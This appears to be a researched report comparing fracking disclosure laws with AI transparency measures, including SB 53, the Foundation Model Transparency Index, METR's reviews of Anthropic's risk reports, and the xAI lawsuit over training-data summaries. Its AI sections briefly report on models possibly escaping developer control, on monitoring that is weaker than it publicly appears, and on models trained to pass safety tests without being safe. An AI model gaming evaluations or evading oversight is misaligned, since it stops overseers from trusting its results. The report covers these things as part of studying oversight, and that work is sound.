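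Spills also became less common, at least in the four states with usable data (Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Pennsylvania), where the team had records of 2,667 spills through 2015. The paper describes the decline as 5–6%, but its model estimates a fall of about 6 percentage points in the chance of an incident in a given watershed and month. That would be a very large drop, since the average chance over the whole period was only 8%. For wastewater incidents alone, the estimated fall of 6 points is larger than the average chance of 4.5%, which makes the size of these estimates somewhat doubtful.

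The number of new fracked wells fell by almost 7% relative to conventional ones, and the amount each well produced didn't change significantly. The team estimated that cleaner operation accounted for more than 90% of the drop in salt. An earlier draft put the fall in new wells at 5% and attributed 14% of the improvement to it, according to *Disclosure and Public Pressure Reduce Fracking-Related Pollution* (2023), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

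It makes sense that companies would take more care before they gave up wells, because the precautions are expensive but affordable. Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates that preventing leaks adds about $800,000 to the cost of a well and that handling its wastewater properly adds about $1.6 million. A well costs $4–12 million in total.

### Placebo tests and other laws

If farming or new housing had caused the drop in salt, other measures of water quality should have changed too. The team tested dissolved oxygen, phosphorus and fecal bacteria, none of which is specific to fracking. Of the eight estimates, only a 3% fall in phosphorus was statistically significant.

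They also tested watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the disclosure laws didn't cover. Salt there fell by an estimated 4% in one version and 6% in the sub-basin version, and neither result was statistically significant. But 6% is more than half of the 9% drop for fracking in the sub-basin version, so the test can't rule out that some other change made drilling areas in general cleaner.

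A more serious problem is that states often changed several rules at once. Ohio, Pennsylvania, Montana, North Dakota and Utah introduced disclosure rules along with other oil and gas regulations, and 58% of the water readings came from these five states. North Dakota's disclosure rule took effect on the same day as new rules on wastewater discharge and well casing.

Bonetti and colleagues adjusted for this by counting each state's wastewater and drilling rules over time. The estimated drop hardly changed within sub-basins (8–9%) and ranged from 13% to 17% within states. But the count treats a minor amendment the same as a ban on dumping, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from that of a strict wastewater rule that began on the same day.

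The study also covers far fewer laws than water readings. When the team accounted for the possibility that readings from the same state share errors, the main results were significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard.

Another known flaw of staggered designs is that states that already have a law can end up as the comparison group for states that adopt one later. The team ran eight versions of a check that removes those states. Six gave significant drops of 10–23%, and the other two gave drops of about 7% that weren't significant. Together, the tests make it likely that the laws, or something that arrived with them, reduced pollution.

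### Newspapers, volunteers and protests

Bonetti and colleagues argue that disclosure worked through public pressure. Once people could see where a company was fracking and which chemicals it was using, a spill could bring more bad publicity, lawsuits or calls for a ban. That gave companies a reason to prevent spills even if no regulator required it.

One of their examples is a 2012 blog post by the nonprofit SkyTruth, which looked up the FracFocus form for a single Chesapeake Energy well in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. SkyTruth told readers that the nearest house was about 300 feet away and that the job had used 133 tons of chemicals. The post drew on the well's location and operator as well as the chemical ingredients.

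To look for this kind of pressure more systematically, the team counted local news articles about fracking's effects on water and the environment, volunteers at local environmental groups, and anti-fracking protests. After the laws, articles increased by roughly 10%, volunteers increased by roughly 6%, and the chance that a county's newspapers reported a protest in a given month rose by 3.4 percentage points. The increases in articles and volunteers were larger in wealthier and better-educated counties.

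The team then checked whether salt fell further in places with more pressure or stricter disclosure. Each p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups really responded alike.

| Comparison | Drop in the first group | Drop in the second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper: present or absent | 17% | 9% | 0.10 |
| Local environmental group: present or absent | 13% | 9% | 0.09 |
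| News coverage after the law: rose or did not | 20% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Volunteers after the law: rose or did not | 30% | 9% | 0.01 |
| Wells owned by publicly traded companies: more or fewer | 13% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Deadline for filing the form: earlier or later | 14% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Trade-secret claims: harder or easier to make | 12% | 6% | 0.29 |

Every gap is in the direction the theory predicts. Spills also fell clearly in places with a newspaper or an environmental group, but not in places without one. The deadline result makes practical sense too, since a volunteer who wants to test a stream for wastewater needs to know about a new well within a few months.

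But watersheds without a local newspaper still improved by 9%, the same as the overall average in this version of the model. So did watersheds without a local environmental group. Local newspapers and groups may have strengthened the effect, but most of it seems to have happened without them. Companies may have been responding to national attention or to the threat of stricter rules.

Other factors could explain the link between public pressure and cleaner water. A county with a newspaper may have better-funded inspectors, and a local scandal could both bring out volunteers and make companies more careful. Public anger might also have produced the laws. Bonetti and colleagues couldn't use states' income, education, politics, drilling or Google searches about fracking to predict when they would act, but a test with only 16 states would detect only the strongest links.

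Finally, they examined three upgrades to FracFocus: a search tool in 2013, a bulk download in 2015 and a new version in 2016. Each was associated with a further drop in salt of about 2.5%, significant only at the 10% level. This is suggestive, but the upgrades reached every state at once, so gradual improvement in how companies handled wastewater during those years would produce much the same results.

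### Residents bought more bottled water

People living near wells also seem to have reacted to disclosure. Chicago Booth's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take Note* describes a study by Anson Jiang and Baohua Xin, who used store-scanner data from 2006 to 2019 to compare counties with and without fracking. They found that disclosure laws raised bottled-water purchases in fracking counties by 13% on average. The increase was larger where local news organizations had investigated fracking chemicals, and among people over 65 and families with children under five.

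The increase was largest where companies fully disclosed their use of highly toxic chemicals, and nearly as large where they claimed trade secrets. Residents may have been reacting to the news that companies were fracking nearby with toxic chemicals, whether or not they could see the full list. They may also have found the missing entries alarming.

Some people were worried before they could read any forms. Wrenn, Klaiber and Jaenicke (2016) estimate that in 2010, two years before Pennsylvania's public disclosure rule, fear of contamination led households in the state's shale counties to spend an extra $10.74 each on bottled water, or more than $19 million in total. Jiang and Xin's before-and-after comparison should account for existing worry, but if fracking and news about it were spreading as the laws took effect, that spread could explain some of the 13%.

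The purchases show that people received the information and acted on it, which is the fourth link in the chain from filing to changed conduct, but not that companies changed what they do, which is the fifth. Residents were paying to protect themselves while the streams around them were apparently getting cleaner.

### Fewer toxic chemicals on the forms

Companies also reported using fewer hazardous chemicals. Bonetti and colleagues calculated the share of the fluid made up of diesel fuels and chemicals that federal water laws list as contaminants or toxic pollutants. That share fell by about one percentage point after the disclosure laws. They say Robert Fetter, who led the study of copying among Pennsylvania operators, found a similar result in his 2022 paper *Fracking, Toxics, and Disclosure*.

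The fall is as large as the average share in their data, which was also about 1%. The median share was far lower, at 0.15%, so a small number of jobs with very high shares may account for much of the fall.

The "before" figures come from companies that volunteered their data. Bonetti and colleagues argue that these companies were probably cleaner than the rest, so the true drop may have been larger than measured. But a rise in secrecy could cause the figures to overstate the drop, because a company that kept using naphthalene but relabeled it "proprietary" would appear to have stopped using it.

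A real switch to safer ingredients doesn't seem to explain the improvement in the streams, though it could still matter to workers, or to neighbors if fluid spilled before a job. Salt fell by similar amounts in watersheds where the reported share of hazardous chemicals changed a lot and in those where it changed little, although neither estimate was statistically significant on its own. The copying that Fetter and colleagues found probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because a well's wastewater carries salt from the rock whatever mix the company uses.

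### What the ingredient lists contributed

The forms disclosed who was fracking, where, when and with which chemicals. The drop in salt shows at most that disclosing all of this together worked. Location and timing may have mattered most, because residents could use them to work out which streams to watch and which company to complain about.

States already required companies to report a well's location when they completed it, but some of these reports were available only on paper at state offices. Colorado, Montana and Utah put theirs online at about the same time as the chemical forms. Bonetti and colleagues found little evidence that putting completion reports online affected water quality, which counts somewhat against the idea that publishing well locations was enough to change it. They also note that these reports are more technical and get little public attention, so residents may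 not have known about them.

The list of chemicals may have mattered mainly because it attracted attention. "Company injects toxic chemicals near school" makes a better headline than "company drills well near school", and it can be true even if several ingredients are secret. On this view, a partial list could create nearly as much pressure as a complete one, though it would still be of little use to a doctor.

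The test of trade-secret rules doesn't settle whether complete lists would have worked better. The team scored states on whether they imposed each of five conditions on a secrecy claim, such as a written justification. Wyoming imposed all five and Texas only one. Salt fell twice as much in states with at least two conditions as in other states, but the gap could easily have been due to chance. NBER's summary of the earlier draft reported a stronger effect in the stricter states without this qualification.

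All 16 states also let companies keep chemical names secret. California didn't, but it is missing from the study because the watersheds with its wells had no usable water readings. Colorado banned secret names after the data end. The test therefore compares states that made secrecy harder with states that made it easier, and can't show what happens in a state where companies have to name every chemical.

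Some evidence suggests that companies used secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Jiang (2024), in *Comply or Explain*, found that operators that innovate little, and so probably have few real secrets to protect, withheld more chemicals at sites with no water monitoring nearby. This pattern appeared only among publicly traded operators, which have more to lose from a public backlash. A study based on monitoring stations would probably miss any harm at those sites.

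## Model cards and system cards, from voluntary practice to California's SB 53

Model cards, like FracFocus forms, began as voluntary disclosures. In January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) began requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report with each release, though they may leave out trade secrets and some other information. The most detailed measure of what companies disclose, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, dates from just before the law took effect. Since then, METR, an outside evaluator, has read some of the material that the developer Anthropic kept from the public.

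### From short cards to long reports

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 because a model that does well on average can still do badly for some groups of people. They wanted developers to report results separately by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. Their two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and a model that scores online comments for toxicity.

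Many developers adopted the format but left the harder parts blank. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of these models tended to rise afterward, so developers may benefit from a good card even if no law requires one.

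People use a chatbot for thousands of jobs, while the smile detector did only one, so system cards cover far more ground. Some developers have also added other documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes periodic risk reports covering several models at once, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic admitted in the report that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of one of the risks.

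A long report can still leave out basic facts, such as the model's size or training data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to find out how often companies disclose these facts. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other companies can build products on.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterward. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data and another for disclosing how much computing power it used for the final training run.

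Two members of the team score each company separately on every indicator and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. The team then sends each company its draft scores, and the company can correct them or disclose more. This raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025.

A company can also earn a point without giving the information. The team counts it as disclosure if a company says it doesn't have a figure, such as the energy its cloud provider used, and names the company that does. The team usually also awards the point if a company explains that a contract forbids it to disclose the information. This is fair to the developer, but even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that the public has all 100 facts. The team also scores companies' statements without checking them against internal records.

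| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | Up to 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 41 | 14–95 |

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* on the project's website is from December 2025. A journal published the paper in 2026 with the same scores.

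### Did companies become more secretive?

Companies' average scores rose in 2024 and then fell. The rise partly reflected a real increase in disclosure, as companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so the questions had not become easier. But the way the team collected information had changed. In 2023 it searched for what was already public, while in 2024 it asked companies to fill in a report, and they knew what would earn a point.

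The fall is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the test. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

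The mix of companies also changed, and only six appear in all three editions. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, and the last two tied for the lowest score. Fewer companies agreed to take part, with seven writing their own reports in 2025, compared with 14 a year earlier. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company told the team it was too busy.

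The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher, averaging roughly 54 against roughly 25 for the other six, as calculated from the group averages that Wan and colleagues published. Companies that agree to take part may already be more open. The same self-selection made the first FracFocus forms in the systems approach look so good. Changes in participation also complicate comparisons of a single company's scores over time. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it had submitted a report in 2024 and did not in 2025.

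Meta and OpenAI submitted reports both times, but their scores fell by 29 and 14 points. Among the six companies in all three editions, they ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second to last in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points on a harder test, so there is little sign that they became more secretive.

The most convincing evidence of a retreat is a company that stops disclosing something it used to. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said it had used 6 × 10²³ computing operations and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its model. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model, although its total score of 66 was the third highest. OpenAI earned no points on computing power in 2025, not even the one for naming the company that supplied its computers, which nine of the thirteen companies earned.

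### What companies leave out

These are the topics on which companies scored worst in 2025, with two of the best for comparison:

| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size and makeup of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| How the company got its training data | 31% |
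| Risks | 32% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero for disclosing the size and makeup of their training data. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, though journalists have reported on many licensing deals. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold this information, as discussed in the sections on California's and the European Union's training-data rules.

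Companies were more willing to publish test results that make a model look good. Twelve of the thirteen published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material had also been in the training data. A model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory, so without that disclosure a reader of a system card can't tell how much of a score to discount.

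IBM scored 95 and earned every point on the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company wants to disclose. They are right in the sense that full disclosure is possible, but IBM may also have less to lose from it. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand this information before they buy, and it estimated that its model cost about $10 million in total. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to protect. The suppliers that named their fracking chemicals in California may also have had less to lose, because fracking jobs there were small.

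### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as "a very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers accountable. DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

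*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. These large developers must publish two main kinds of document.

The first is a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to reduce the risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The company must review the framework every year. After an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons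 for the change within 30 days.

The second is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to include little beyond the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact them. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card or model card containing this information meets the requirement, so companies that already published one could keep their format.

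SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests or set limits for models. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can face a penalty for failing to follow its framework. The penalty gives companies some reason to comply, but it also encourages vague drafting, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test before release.

Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The public doesn't see these summaries. The section "Reporting AI incidents" covers the separate duties to report safety incidents.

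### Redactions and enforcement

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, a company can redact its report without prior approval, and it doesn't automatically send the state the missing text. The federal fracking rule of 2015 would have worked in much the same way. Readers of a redacted AI report should learn what kind of information is missing, which is more than they learn from the word "proprietary" on a FracFocus form. But a company could use the exception to tell them less, by arguing that even describing a passage would reveal the secret, and readers couldn't judge whether that was true.

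The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for these penalties. A researcher who suspects that a redaction hides something other than a trade secret can complain to the attorney general, but has no procedure like Wyoming's for making a company prove its claim in court.

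Late or missing reports will be much easier to catch than incomplete ones. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a system card, and the law sets the release date as the deadline. Counting late and missing reports, as Konschnik and Dayalu did for FracFocus, would therefore be fairly simple. But only the developer has the full results of its tests, so an outsider would need access to them to check whether a report is complete.

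### METR's first reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It began examining companies' private material on a larger scale in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside those companies could get out of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

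A review can also show that a company's published argument is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR's review had prompted Anthropic to revise a safety document, which is at least a step toward changing the company's conduct, though rewriting a report is easier than changing how a company trains its models.

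By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In October, three METR researchers reviewed that part of the new report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which included passages the public could not read, and did not inspect the systems it described.

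The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. A reader who saw only the word "low" would have missed most of this. By their reasoning, the rating will also go out of date quickly, because the models keep getting more capable.

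Examples that Anthropic had cut from the public report also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason, these redactions made the company look somewhat safer than the full report did.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method, none of which altered their conclusions. The veto still matters when judging reviews as a group, because the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks.

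### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The terms improved for later work. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team had, as well as company computers and desks. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reported that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and soon used that right heavily.

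METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze data. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

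METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. The main evidence was that an index combining scores from many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, it got 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

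It also guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added roughly 80% to the old pace and everything else about 20%. Lorica reports METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Readers can see these conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe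 without revealing their contents. Developers who have to justify a redaction under SB 53 are likely to face the same difficulty.

Anthropic's reason resembles the one that makers of fracking additives gave, that competitors would use the information. Anthropic's case is stronger in one respect, because if faster AI progress is dangerous, as some people in the industry believe, publishing a method that speeds it up could harm the public as well as the company. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose it mainly serves.

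### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A report can change considerably between its private and public versions. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

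METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence therefore described the central estimate accurately, but it conveyed much more certainty than the company had. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than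 on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that the review may have played a part, but Anthropic's stated reason doesn't confirm this.

Ordinary readers could not have found the problem in that sentence from the public report alone. They needed someone who had seen both versions and was free to describe the difference.

### Private review and public evidence

Outside review of this kind is a form of tiered disclosure, in which a regulator or outside reviewer sees more than the public does. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organizations publish about the effects of their models, warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor private disclosure. The group argues that private disclosure can't create public trust by itself.

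Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more technical objection. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer may report good scores on a safety test when training has merely taught the model to do well on that test. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, which other researchers can't challenge or learn from unless they see the evidence.

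METR's own results give this objection some weight. Its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic varied almost threefold with the method of analysis, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same evidence differently. Still, without METR's access the public would have had only Anthropic's account and not known that the company's private estimate was so close to two.

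The American government has since backed outside auditing. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

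## California's training-data law and the xAI lawsuit

SB 53 lets AI developers cut trade secrets from the reports they publish. An earlier California law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has no such provision. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind their generative AI systems, the kind that produce text, images or other content. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with summaries that don't name a single dataset. Elon Musk's company xAI also published a summary, but it sued to block the law, arguing that a fuller one would hand its trade secrets to rivals. (The company's name is now SpaceXAI.)

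### Twelve topics and no form

Under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*, the summary must cover at least these topics:

1. the datasets' sources or owners
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, for which ranges are enough
4. what types of data they contain
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
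7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data, which software generates

The law covers free and paid systems released since January 2022. A developer must post the documentation before it releases a system or substantially modifies one. The law applies to companies of any size, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may count as a developer. It exempts only systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies.

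Each developer posts the summary on its own website, in any form. There is no central registry like FracFocus, so a reader comparing ten companies has to find ten pages. Missing summaries are also hard to count, because nobody keeps a list of every company that has fine-tuned a model for the public. Fracked wells did appear in other records, and outsiders found unreported jobs by comparing those records with FracFocus.

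AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee thought the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department requested money for enforcement, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reported that in March 2026 xAI complained that the state still hadn't properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

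### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. (In the European Union, OpenAI published a separate summary for its GPT-6 Astra model.) Anthropic's is longer and goes through the topics one at a time. This table compares them on eleven of the twelve topics, using the passages from Anthropic's document quoted or described in Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note, and by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

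| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet data from a web crawler, third parties, users, data-labeling services |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual material | Text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| Copyright and similar rights | Some data "may be protected" | Some data may be covered |
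| Bought or licensed | Mentions partnerships but not their terms | Mentions commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | May include some | "Incidentally" present in internet data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include some | May include some |
| Cleaning | "A variety of techniques" | Tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Collection period | From about 2018, still going on | Refers readers to its model and system cards |
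| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

On the remaining topic, the data's purpose, OpenAI says they help its systems "better understand human language and the world".

Readers learn very little from the figures for size. A token is a small piece of text, image or sound that a model processes as a unit, and "trillions" could mean 2 trillion or 900 trillion. Johnston thinks Anthropic's "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, pointing out that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. "Billions" would mislead most readers, though one could defend it because 15 trillion is 15,000 billion.

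The answers on copyright are no better. A company could truthfully write that its data "may" include protected material whether it had licensed nearly everything or downloaded millions of pirated books. Litigation over Anthropic's training data revealed more about its sources than its summary did. Johnston notes that the summary didn't mention the collections of pirated books that the litigation brought to light, or the company's project to buy and scan printed books.

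Some dates are also missing or unclear. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its latest public model at the time, but Johnston found no collection period there. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released the GPT-3 language model in 2020. OpenAI may be counting only the systems the law covers, but it doesn't explain the date.

ChatGPT users can at least learn that OpenAI trains on their content and that they can opt out, but an illustrator can't learn whether a particular drawing was in the data, or even which websites to check.

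Johnston also gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write a disclosure for an imaginary AI company, as vaguely as possible. Some of the results closely resembled Anthropic's summary and included nearly identical phrases. If a chatbot can write much of the summary from the law and general knowledge of the industry, the summary can't contain much information about Anthropic. Even so, Johnston thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best of the three.

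xAI (2025) put its summary in the safety framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. Someone looking for training data might not think to open it. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. In court, xAI calls it a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals no trade secrets.

Goodwin predicted that other developers would copy the first summaries, and later summaries were much the same. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation from Thinking Machines Lab, a newer developer.

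Part of the problem is the list of topics that companies must cover. Johnston objects that the law requires companies to disclose when they first used a dataset but not whether the data included information about biological weapons. Companies also don't have to report whether the data overlaps with the tests they use to evaluate their models.

### Is a list of sources a trade secret?

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a federal judge to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. The company claimed trade secrets in the sources of its data, the amount it uses and the way it cleans them.

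xAI argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a developer with a source that rivals lack has an advantage until they find out about it. For legal data, for example, any developer would think of the courts' own websites, but some may also use less obvious collections, such as the legal website Justia. A rival that learned of a useful source could get the same data. Knowing how much data xAI had would help a rival estimate what it was missing, and knowing how xAI cleaned the data would show what xAI considered worth keeping. According to Popular AI, the company argued in a later brief that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

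The worry is reasonable, because gas operators in Pennsylvania seem to have learned something from one another's forms, as "Who checks a trade-secret claim, and what disclosure costs innovators" described. But those forms named specific chemicals, while a statement that xAI uses "public internet data" is too general to help a rival.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that a trade secret is property and that publishing it destroys it. In one version of the argument, forced disclosure is automatically a taking because the owner loses the right to exclude others from the secret. In the other, a court decides whether there was a taking by weighing the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, the economic damage, and the character of the government's action.

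The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that pesticide makers had to give EPA. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property. It held that Monsanto could claim a taking for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, because it then knew the conditions and still chose to seek approval for its pesticides.

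On that reasoning, xAI's claim is strongest for its older models. The company started work in early 2023 and had released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it could have known what California would require, though it may have gathered some of their training data earlier.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each cigarette brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. A federal appeals court in Boston ruled that this was an unconstitutional taking. The lists would have made it much easier to reverse-engineer a brand, and in a passage xAI quotes, the court wanted "more than a possible beneficial effect" before a state destroyed valuable secrets. But the decision doesn't bind courts in California, and a list of ingredients for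 each brand is far more specific than anything AI companies have published under AB 2013.

That difference may be xAI's biggest problem. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. If California accepts their summaries, xAI will probably have to show why a similar summary would reveal its secrets when theirs did not.

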